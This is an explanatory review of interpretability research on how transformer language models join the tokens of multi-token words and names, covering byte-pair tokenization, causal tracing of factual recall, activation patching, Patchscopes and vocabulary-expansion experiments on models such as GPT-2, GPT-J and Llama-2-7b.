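# How language models assemble names that span several tokens, and what this means for explanations of factual recall

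## Why is a name that spans several tokens a problem for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually in the vocabulary, but most names of people, places and works aren't, so the tokenizer splits them into two or more tokens. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example of "Space Needle", the name of an observation tower in Seattle, which becomes `Space`, `Need` and `le`.

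This is a problem because facts belong to whole names. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has used a fact about the tower that doesn't follow from `le` or `Need` alone. The network has to combine the tokens into a representation of the tower. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, call this step detokenization. They also have a standard account of how models recall facts about a named subject, in which the last token of the name has a special role. Researchers developed both ideas in 2022 and 2023, mostly through experiments on models that are small by 2026 standards, because the methods require full access to a model's internal values.

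### How the tokenizer cuts a name

Developers typically fix the vocabulary before training, using byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. The procedure first splits every word in a body of text into single characters. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, weighting each word by its frequency, and merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it appears. It repeats the counting and merging, and the developer chooses only the number of merges. If `t` followed by `h` is the most common pair, `th` joins the vocabulary, and a later round may merge `th` and `e` into `the`. The final vocabulary consists of the initial characters plus one symbol per merge. It has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), 32,000 for Llama-2-7b (Meta, 2023) and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b (Meta,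 2024).

The merges don't depend on meaning. A frequent word ends up as a single symbol, while a rarer one stays split into whatever fragments the merges produce. The 2015 version also doesn't merge pairs across word boundaries, so a two-word name can never become one token, however well known it is.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give examples from Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`. The underscore marks a space before the word, and none of the tokens is "north" or "east". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, `_Hawai` and `i`, while lowercase "hawaii" becomes four, `_ha`, `w`, `ai` and `i`. Spaces matter too. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that in EleutherAI's open Pythia models, "Harvard" is one token after a space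 and otherwise two, `Har` and `vard`. So the same name can reach the network as quite different sequences. For any given text, the tokenizer produces exactly one split, the canonical tokenization, although other sequences of vocabulary entries would spell the same letters.

Even fragments that are words can be misleading. "Patrolling" splits into `pat` and `rolling`, and its meaning has nothing to do with either. The same is true of "Neil Young", whose parts are a first name and an adjective. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the network must store such combinations somehow, just as an English speaker must learn the meaning of "break a leg" separately from the meanings of its words. They call this hypothetical store an implicit vocabulary, a mapping learned in training from arbitrary groups of tokens to units of meaning.

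### How the pieces can meet

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the design of a transformer restricts where a name can come together. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. That vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own and is simply the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and in symbols, for position i and layer l,

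h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the state of the stream, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds.

Attention consists of several heads working side by side. A head assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, takes information from the streams at those positions in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each position separately, so only attention can carry information from `Need` to `le`. The MLP at `le` can then respond to the combination. GPT-2 runs attention first and the MLP second within each layer. The Pythia models and GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters from 2021, run the two in parallel, so their first MLP receives information only about the current token, and no MLP can respond to a combination before the second layer.

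Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. (Feucht and colleagues found signs of such a removal at the last token of a name, which they call token erasure.)

Attention in these models passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the last token of a name is the first position that can draw on the whole name. When the network processes `Space`, the text could continue with "Space Jam" or "Space Station" as easily as with "Space Needle", so the network has no basis for adding anything about Seattle. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a name before its last token. After `The`, `E` and `iff`, it may already have enough to settle on the Eiffel Tower, before it reaches `el` and `Tower`. How early a name becomes recognisable depends on how well known it is and on the surrounding text.

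However, the architecture does not require a model to gather the name there, because every later position in the sentence can also attend directly to `Space` and `Need`. The evidence that models do gather it at the last subject token (the final token of the name a prompt is about) comes from two kinds of experiment.

### Probes and patches

The first kind is the linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through a model, saves the vectors at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict a known property of the text from those vectors alone. If the classifier does well on new examples, the vectors encode the property in a form that a weighted sum of their entries can recover. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict the previous token from the vector at the current one.

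It is easy to infer too much from a good probe score. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random tokens, which may only have learned to detect people. A probe also offers little insight into causes, because a vector can contain information that the model doesn't use.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal vector. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the vector from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the answer changes, the vector matters for that answer on that prompt.

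### Causal tracing

The best-known application of patching to facts is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which internal states of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, determine its factual predictions. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle".

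1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores every state h(i, l).
2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model loses information about what the sentence is about and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run the noise is the same, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts the clean state back. Everything after that point computes as usual.

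Write o for the correct answer and P for the probability that the model gives it. Two quantities follow.

Total effect = P(o; clean) − P(o; corrupted)

Indirect effect of h = P(o; corrupted, with h restored) − P(o; corrupted)

In the Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, a total effect of 0.922. A state that brought the probability back up to 0.5, for example, would have an indirect effect of 0.499.

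Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 factual statements. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. As expected, states near the end of the network at the final position of the prompt had large indirect effects, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. They also discovered a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention's contribution.

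A state in the residual stream is a running sum, though, so restoring the clean state at layer 15 also restores everything that earlier layers had written at that position, including any joining of the name that had already happened. We therefore can't use the 8.7 points alone to separate a step that identifies the Space Needle from a step that looks up where it is. Another test by Meng and colleagues helps. They froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values and repeated the restorations. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring one from higher layers still did. Freezing attention in the same way did not make this difference. So the model needs the MLPs of the middle layers to turn the early state into an answer, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs store the facts. In their account, each MLP takes an input that encodes a subject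 and outputs memorised properties of it, and attention in the high layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt.

The follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), contains evidence of the joining step in GPT-J. Causal tracing showed a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token, which GPT-2 XL had not shown. The paper suggested that GPT-J is "recognizing and chunking the n-gram subject name" there (an n-gram is a run of n tokens). Freezing attention at that token did not change the curve of causal effects, so the researchers judged attention unimportant for recalling the fact and focused on the MLPs. That was reasonable for their purpose of editing facts in the MLP weights, but it left the assembly of the name largely unexamined.

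The inference from "this site matters" to "the fact is stored here" has not held up as well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed that editing weights outside the places identified by tracing can change a fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe this finding in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and take the discrepancy as a reason to study how recall unfolds rather than where facts are stored.

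### Recall in three steps

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and the model supplies the attribute, in this case "Apple".

Their main tool, attention knockout, sets the attention weight from one position to another to zero in a band of layers (nine for GPT-2, five for GPT-J). They then measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and the layers sensitive to this came earlier. From these and further experiments they built a three-step account, which later work usually takes as its starting point.

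In the first step, subject enrichment, the state at the last subject token accumulates information about the subject over the early and middle layers. To measure this, Geva and colleagues used the model's output layer to convert the state into a ranking of vocabulary entries. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the percentage of the top 50 entries that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Joe Montana", the American football quarterback, the top entries in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The attributes rate at the last subject token climbed to nearly 50%, far above the rate at the first subject token or at the token after the name.

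The token embeddings alone give a much lower rate. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a subject's tokens (`Piet`, `ro`, `Men`, `nea` for the sprinter Pietro Mennea), the attributes rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Most of the increase over the layers depends on the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at the last subject token lowered GPT-2's attributes rate by about 88%, while switching off ten attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. The smaller drop is weak evidence that a name needs little joining, because they measured the rate at layer 40, which leaves about thirty other layers where attention can still bring in information from the earlier tokens.

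In the second step, relation propagation, information from the rest of the prompt ("is owned by") moves to the final position. In the third step, attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers combine this relation with the enriched subject and extract the attribute that completes the prompt. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the update from at least one attention sublayer had the model's eventual answer as its top vocabulary entry. The same was true of the MLP sublayers in 31.3% of prompts. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention did more than copy an answer that was already at the top.

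Blocking the final position's attention to the last subject token lowered the 68.2% to 37.7%, and blocking its attention to the whole subject lowered it to 30.2%, so the last token accounts for most of the loss. But blocking the final position's attention to itself lowered it nearly as much, to 39.4%, so a drop of that size doesn't prove that a position holds the fact.

Geva and colleagues note two limitations of their analysis. The conversion into vocabulary entries is only approximate, especially in the early layers, where names are assembled. A knockout may also fail to isolate two positions, because information may already have passed between them in layers below the blocked ones. The two groups disagree about where facts are stored. Geva and colleagues locate them across early MLPs and the weights of attention heads, whereas Meng and colleagues had hypothesized that they are in the MLPs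 of the middle layers. Both groups agree that the last subject token is important.

### Where the word "detokenization" comes from

Neither group used the term "de-tokenization", which comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, from the AI company Anthropic, is about a modified MLP designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. In models of 16 to 64 layers, they noticed that many early-layer neurons responded to words or phrases spread over several tokens. One fired on `ing` when the previous token was `Trend`. They described such neurons as mapping the artificial structure of tokens onto something more meaningful, and called this de-tokenization. In the last layers they saw the reverse, which they named "re-tokenization". For example, one neuron fired on `st` and raised the probability of `rag`, as a step in writing "stragglers". They called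 these findings very preliminary, and their evidence came mostly from inspecting the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly.

Gurnee and colleagues showed a year later how misleading such texts can be. They searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to 21 compound expressions such as "social security" and "prime factors" but not to either word in other contexts. On a much larger body of text, the many neurons that had seemed nearly perfect fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A single neuron therefore can't identify "social security", but three together can. Each responds to that phrase and to a different mix of others, and the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost completely from everything else. Gurnee and colleagues considered recognizing phrases in this way a primary function of early layers, and described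 a "pseudo-vocabulary" too large for each item to have its own neuron.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made this idea the first part of a general scheme in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The models usually kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer severely damaged their predictions. From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference. In the first, detokenization, the model uses nearby context to turn raw tokens into coherent entities. In the second, feature engineering, it builds up information about those entities without yet moving towards a prediction. From about halfway through the layers, prediction ensembling turns that information into candidates for the next token, with many neurons contributing. In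 the last layers, residual sharpening suppresses the candidates that don't belong.

The first-layer result is weaker evidence that models join tokens than it looks. Lad and colleagues read the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and losing that would also hurt predictions on text made entirely of one-token words. Their attention measurements are more directly relevant to names. Heads in early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, and attends most strongly to the first.

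Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between the scheme's stages are fuzzy, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to a particular kind of token. They suggest that factual recall is likely to have its own pattern of processing. Later papers have kept the term "detokenization". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, use it to describe how the first-layer weights of GPT-2 favour tokens that are close by and belong together, such as `Liber` before `tarian`. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, define it as the gathering of subwords into word-level representations, and trace it in Llama-2-7b to a two-stage process in layer 1.

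## What shows that models rebuild whole words from fragments?

The earliest evidence for detokenization came from single neurons in the MLPs, such as the one that fires on `ing` after `Trend`. Such a neuron shows that the network combines information from a word's fragments at its last token, but not that it forms a representation of the whole word there or that later layers use one. To test this, researchers studied hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream after each layer. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest set of these experiments, mainly on Llama-2-7b.

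### What a firing neuron shows

Elhage and colleagues found their examples in models with a modified MLP, after making almost no progress with early-layer neurons in ordinary models. To judge whether a neuron had a clear meaning, one researcher spent a minute or two on about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and passed it if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to what it does when it fires weakly. They also found three early neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans text. These neurons also depend on the surrounding text, but they don't join the pieces of a split word.

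Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most, from a sample of 10 billion tokens, it fired on `he` in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

A neuron may fire on a person's name because of a fact about that person, rather than because it helps assemble the name. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of particular kinds of athletes. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the athletes' sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

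Switching a neuron off is a better test of whether the model relies on it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons that respond to French text. Setting one to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has over 40 times as many neurons. Compound words are harder to test this way because no single neuron identifies one.

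### Words and shuffled fragments

Kaplan and colleagues first compared real words with meaningless strings of tokens. From the Gutenberg corpus of books, they took 10,000 English words that the Llama-2 tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between these words while keeping each token's position, so the `ing` of "directing" could only end a nonword.

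For each layer, they classified the state at the last token by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. This classifier has no trained weights, so a good score means that words and nonwords already lie in different regions of the vector space. In the first layers it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Three other open models, Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, showed a similar trend.

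The classifier might only have picked up on tokens that often occur together. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues ran it on the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, and accuracy reached only 61%. They concluded that the difference the classifier detects depends on a complete word. That seems likely, but the check isn't decisive because a middle fragment such as the `h` of `un`, `h`, `appiness` fits many possible words, so a signal based only on how often tokens occur together would also be weaker there.

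The real words that the classifier rejected were often rare or complex ones, such as "Unitarianism". Many names are rarer than that.

### Reading the whole word from one vector

A model that can tell words from nonwords may still not identify which word it is reading. To test for this, Kaplan and colleagues took words that are a single token in the vocabulary and split them artificially, for example "cats" into `ca` and `ts`. The tokenizer would never produce these splits, but the model already has an embedding for "cats" to compare with. If the model joins the fragments, its hidden state at `ts` should come to resemble that embedding.

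To test whether models rebuild whole words from fragments, Kaplan and colleagues adapted the logit lens. The standard version reads a hidden state through the model's output layer, much as Geva and colleagues did. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the input embedding closest to the hidden state, because they wanted to identify the current word and not the predicted next token. They split each word at random into two to five tokens and gave the model the preceding 100 tokens of Wikipedia text as context.

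In Llama-2-7b, the closest entry was often the original word from layer 8 onwards, and at layer 15 this was true in more than 80% of cases. The rate then fell, possibly because the state begins to represent the model's prediction of the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the closest entry was the original word in at least one layer. Rates without context were similar but slightly lower.

Misspellings gave a similar but weaker result. For example, dropping a letter from "development" can split it into `de`, `vel` and `oment`. The model's state still came to resemble the correctly spelled word for about 40% of words around layer 15, and for 66% in at least one layer. This is good evidence that the early layers do more than store the fragments side by side, because the fragments don't spell the correct word.

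The logit lens can't be used for a word that has no vocabulary entry, which is the usual situation for a name. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a method that covers this case by having the model put its own hidden state into words. The researcher runs the model on a source text and saves the state h(i, l) at position i and layer l. A second run uses a different text, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder token. At the placeholder's position i* and a chosen layer l*, the researcher overwrites the state with the saved one:

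h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l))

Here h* is the state in the second run, and f is an optional transformation that in the simplest case leaves the vector unchanged. The model then continues from layer l* and writes an answer. Nothing else from the source text enters the second run, so any information in the answer about that text must have come through that vector.

The results depend on the target prompt, so to study names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one that leads the model to describe whatever its placeholder stands for. They fed in states from the last token of "Alexander the Great". As the states came from later layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to `Wales` in "Diana, Princess of Wales",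 using a model with 40 layers. Across the paper's examples of people, countries and television shows, the correct description typically emerged in the first 20 layers. The earlier tokens of a name also seemed to enter the vector in reverse order, starting with the one nearest the end, though the paper says this needs study at scale.

Kaplan and colleagues used a plainer prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where X is the state from the last token of a multi-token word. For "unhappiness", the model has to write out all three tokens from that single vector. Llama-2-7b repeated 64% of words correctly with states from layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% with a state from at least one layer. Llama-3-8b and Yi-6B did somewhat better overall.

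Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the second run can add information that the vector didn't contain. The warning applies to Kaplan and colleagues' experiment because they insert the vector at the input, so it passes through all 32 layers again, including the early ones that normally join fragments. The model may therefore assemble the word partly in the second run.

The vector might also carry the fragments as a list. Feucht and colleagues showed that a probe can often read the previous token from the current one's state, so a model could perhaps repeat "unhappiness" by writing out `un`, `h` and `appiness` without having joined them. A repetition test on shuffled nonwords would help check this, since a list should work equally well for those, but Kaplan and colleagues don't report one. The forced splits are therefore stronger evidence than the repetition test, though the repetition test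 is closer to the case of names. The forced splits need no second run, and the state has to end up near an embedding that the model learned separately from the fragments.

The failures are ambiguous too. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that failed may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for a store of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the model could also store a word in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out.

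### Does the model use the joined word?

As with probes, successful decoding doesn't prove that the model uses the word at that point. One way to test this is to remove the word and see what the model then gets wrong. Kaplan and colleagues knew what to remove because they had an account of how the model joins fragments.

Kaplan and colleagues describe two stages. First, attention brings the earlier fragments to the last token. Across 5,571 two-token words in Llama-2-7b, the second token attended to the first much more strongly in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) than single-token words attended to whatever came before them. This attention dropped by up to 90% in the following layers. In the second stage, the MLPs use the combined fragments to look up a stored word and add its representation to the residual stream. As evidence for this stage, the researchers applied the logit lens to the MLP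 outputs in the misspelling experiment. For 70% of words, at least one MLP output matched the intended word (the paper's introduction gives 85%). These matches appeared a few layers before the hidden state resembled the word.

They then switched off the MLP outputs that matched the word, which came from about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. In a test on words such as "eating", split into `eat` and `ing`, the hidden state matched the whole word 18% of the time, down from 85%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

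This test is partly circular, though. Kaplan and colleagues chose the outputs because they pointed towards the embedding of "eating", then measured how close the state came to that same embedding. Removing those outputs was almost bound to lower the score.

Their next experiment avoids the problem by measuring the model's output. They gave Llama-2-7b prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is", with single-token country names split in two. The table shows how often it produced the right capital.

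| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs off | 74% |
| Name split, MLP outputs matching the country off | 41% |

The 33-point gap between the last two rows is the paper's best evidence that the model relies on the joined name. It doesn't quite isolate the name, because switching off an MLP output removes everything the MLP wrote at that position. According to Geva and colleagues, MLPs at the last subject token also add facts about the subject, so some of the lost capitals may be due to lost facts about the country. The experiment also covers only one relation and only names common enough to be one token in the vocabulary. A person's name split into four tokens might behave differently.

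### Adding joined words to the vocabulary

If one vector can stand for a whole word, it should work as an ordinary vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding multi-token words to Llama-2-7b's vocabulary without changing the network's own weights. Each added word needs an input embedding, which represents the word in the model's input, and an output vector, which the model uses to predict the word.

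1. They ran the Patchscopes test on the last token's state at every layer, and kept the state from the earliest layer l at which the model reproduced the word. Words that never came back were left in pieces.
2. They converted that state into an embedding with a linear map T, which they fitted using only the existing vocabulary. T minimizes the sum of ‖T h(t) − e(t)‖² over all existing tokens t, where h(t) is the token's state at layer l and e(t) is its embedding. T may rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. A second map of the same kind produced the output vector.
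3. They refined the new vectors in a short training run, which adjusted only two matrices shared by all the new words.

For comparison, they applied the same procedure to a simpler starting point, the average of the embeddings of the word's tokens. The accuracy columns below show the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly over all text.

| Text | Words tried | Words added | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, joined vectors | Accuracy, averaged embeddings |
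|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 14,100 | 10,100 | 10.5% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 9,500 | 5,400 | 13.5% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 4,400 | 700 | 14.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The joined vectors barely reduced accuracy, while the averages reduced it considerably, especially in Arabic. With a joined vector, the model continued the text nearly as well even though later positions could no longer attend to the earlier fragments. One vector can therefore be enough, at least for the words that passed the first step, which only 16% did in Arabic. Accuracy over running text is also a coarse measure, and we can't tell from it whether the model could still recall facts about a person whose name had been replaced in this way.

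Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the method to languages that tokenizers split very finely. The tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English. They worked mainly with this model, in 14 languages. In each language, they added the new words and then tuned the embeddings.

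For most languages not written in the Latin alphabet, joined vectors beat the other starting points on topic classification and reading comprehension, in several cases by around 20 points. Joined vectors did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to weaker hidden states. In Latin-alphabet languages, the simple average did best. This weakens the case that a model needs joined vectors to perform well after such an expansion, although the extra tuning may have made the starting point matter less than it did for Kaplan and colleagues.

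Mehta and colleagues also found that the model can reproduce parts of words before it can reproduce the whole. The model receives "Layla" as `L`, `ay` and `la`. The state at `ay` already yields "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at `la` yields "Layla" in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization. Their method, FragMend, adds these parts to the vocabulary as well as whole words. With only 1,000 training texts per language, it found two to three times as many new entries as the whole-word method.

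They take this as a sign that the inner lexicon has structure, with parts of words as steps toward whole ones. The finding is also somewhat at odds with the idea that models look up stored words. A lexicon is less likely to contain strings that are only the beginnings of words, and if such strings can be read out, the vector may in some cases just be accumulating tokens. Because Mehta and colleagues rely on the same kind of repetition prompt, their results can't show whether the model is looking up words or accumulating tokens.

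## Which parts of the network join the fragments, and how many layers does it take?

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention brings the earlier fragments to the last token and the MLPs turn them into a word. Most of their evidence concerned whole layers, so it didn't show which components are responsible or what passes between them. In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter studied both questions by patching one component at a time, mainly in Llama-2-7b. For words of two tokens, they traced most of the process to layer 1, which is the second of the model's 32 layers because they count from zero. The rest of this section uses the same numbering.

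### Scoring a rebuilt word

Before patching anything, Busigin and Pinter needed a number for how well the model had rebuilt a word. They collected 8,933 lowercase English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer keeps whole, and split them artificially, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The model processes each word once whole and once split, with nothing before it except the token that marks the start of a text. Their measure, canonicity, compares the two runs near the end of the network:

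canonicity = cos( h_split(last fragment, 30), h_whole(word, 30) )

Here h is the residual stream after layer 30, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The formula doesn't use the last layer because that layer reshapes the state to predict the next token.

When canonicity is high, the model also continues the text in much the same way. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity and found that the split and whole versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time in the top fifth, but only 24% in the bottom fifth.

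"Advanced" shows what a low score means. After `ad` and `vanced`, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the whole word, such as "technology". When the word is split grammatically, into `advance` and `d`, the model instead predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats `d` as the beginning of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, its top prediction after `show` and `n` is "ights".

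### Pairs of words that share a fragment

The model can fail to rebuild a split word because too little information about the first fragment reaches the last one, or because the MLPs don't combine the fragments well. To separate these causes, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of two-token splits that share one fragment. In each pair, the model rebuilds one word well and the other badly, with canonicity scores at least 0.30 apart.

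| Shared fragment | Rebuilt well (canonicity) | Rebuilt badly (canonicity) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | `po` + `or` (0.91) | `err` + `or` (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | `fo` + `lder` (0.94) | `fo` + `od` (0.51) | 6,254 |

When two names share their last fragment, the MLPs at that position start from the same local input, so any difference between the names must arrive there through attention. If the names share their first fragment instead, attention can bring in nearly the same information for both, and the difference must come from how the network processes the last fragment.

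They then copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one, and let the model finish. They scored the result by its similarity to the successful word:

gap closed = (s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed)

Each s is the cosine similarity at layer 30 between a run's state and the state for the unsplit successful word, which is "poor" in the first example. A score of 100% would mean that the run on `err` and `or` ends up as close to "poor" as the run on `po` and `or` does. Before patching, similarity averaged about 0.43 for the failed runs and 0.95 for the successful ones.

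For pairs with the same last fragment, patching the output of layer 1 attention closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Patches before layer 1 had no effect. The MLPs contributed less, peaking at 28% in layer 2.

For pairs with the same first fragment, patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs in the two runs were already nearly the same (average cosine similarity 0.95). Patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

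Two further checks support the attention result. First, the patch changed the model's predictions. In pairs that share the last fragment, it raised agreement with the whole word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%. A patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%, and the successful splits themselves reached 60.4%. Second, the effect is much weaker when there are no fragments to join. On a version of the measure that works for both cases, the same intervention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

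The MLP result is less secure. The two runs in those pairs have different last fragments, such as `lder` and `od`, so the patched MLP output also includes anything the MLP would write for `lder` alone, which could move the run towards "folder" without any joining. A good control would take the MLP output from another word with the same ending, such as `ho` and `lder`, but Busigin and Pinter used an unrelated word. The 28% from the other set of pairs avoids this problem because the last fragments match. However, Busigin and Pinter point out that an MLP that merely passed on attention's signal could also produce that effect.

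### What attention brings and what the MLP does with it

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query at the current position with a key at every position it can attend to. It then copies a third vector, the value, from each position. Busigin and Pinter patched these parts separately. Almost the entire effect came from the values at the first fragment, while patching queries, keys or weights changed very little.

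That is partly a result of their setup. The only earlier tokens are a start marker and one fragment, so a head's attention weights probably differ little from word to word. In a full sentence, a head first has to attend to the right earlier tokens.

Patching heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 together closes 39% of the gap. Head 27 closes 17% by itself, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%. Patching all three closes more than the 24% sum, so the heads reinforce one another.

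The combined output of the three heads aligns only weakly with the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Still, the more it points in that direction, the better the word tends to come out at layer 30 (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter therefore describe the attention output as a small push towards the word, which the MLP combines with the last fragment.

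They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the MLP does this. The idea that MLPs retrieve stored words draws on a common view of the MLP as a key-value memory, in which each neuron has a key, the input pattern it responds to, and a value, the vector it writes:

m(x) = Σ f(k_n · x) v_n

The sum runs over the neurons n, where k_n and v_n are the key and value of neuron n, and f is a nonlinear function. If the MLP retrieved a word this way, one might expect the match to either succeed or fail.

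To test for such a switch, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by a factor α between 0 and 4. At α = 0, which removes the output, average canonicity was 0.78. It rose smoothly to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal setting, and then fell. They saw no threshold or step, and concluded that the lack of one rules out discrete key-value retrieval.

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it scales the MLP's output after the MLP has already computed it. If the MLP did retrieve a stored vector for "table", halving the output would add half of that vector to the stream, and the similarity could still change smoothly. A better test would be to vary the input, for instance by adding attention's signal in small steps, and check whether the output jumps at some point. So the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues remains open.

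The same experiment also shows that layers other than layer 1 contribute. Canonicity stays at 0.78 without layer 1's MLP output, and removing layer 0's MLP output does similar damage. From layer 4 on, removing any one MLP's output has little effect.

### Longer words

Names often have more than two tokens, and Busigin and Pinter extended the test to words of up to six. They again used words that also have a single-token form, and built pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as `ant`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion` and `part`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion`. This time they copied the entire residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap.

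The patch reached 80% at layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. Adding a third token takes about three more layers, and each token after that takes less than one. The distance between the differing fragment and the last one also matters. In three-token words that differ only in the middle fragment, which is next to the last one, the patch reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

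These numbers mark when the last fragment has enough information for later layers to finish assembling the word, which happens before the word can be read out. In the same model, Kaplan and colleagues could often read out the word only from layer 8 onward.

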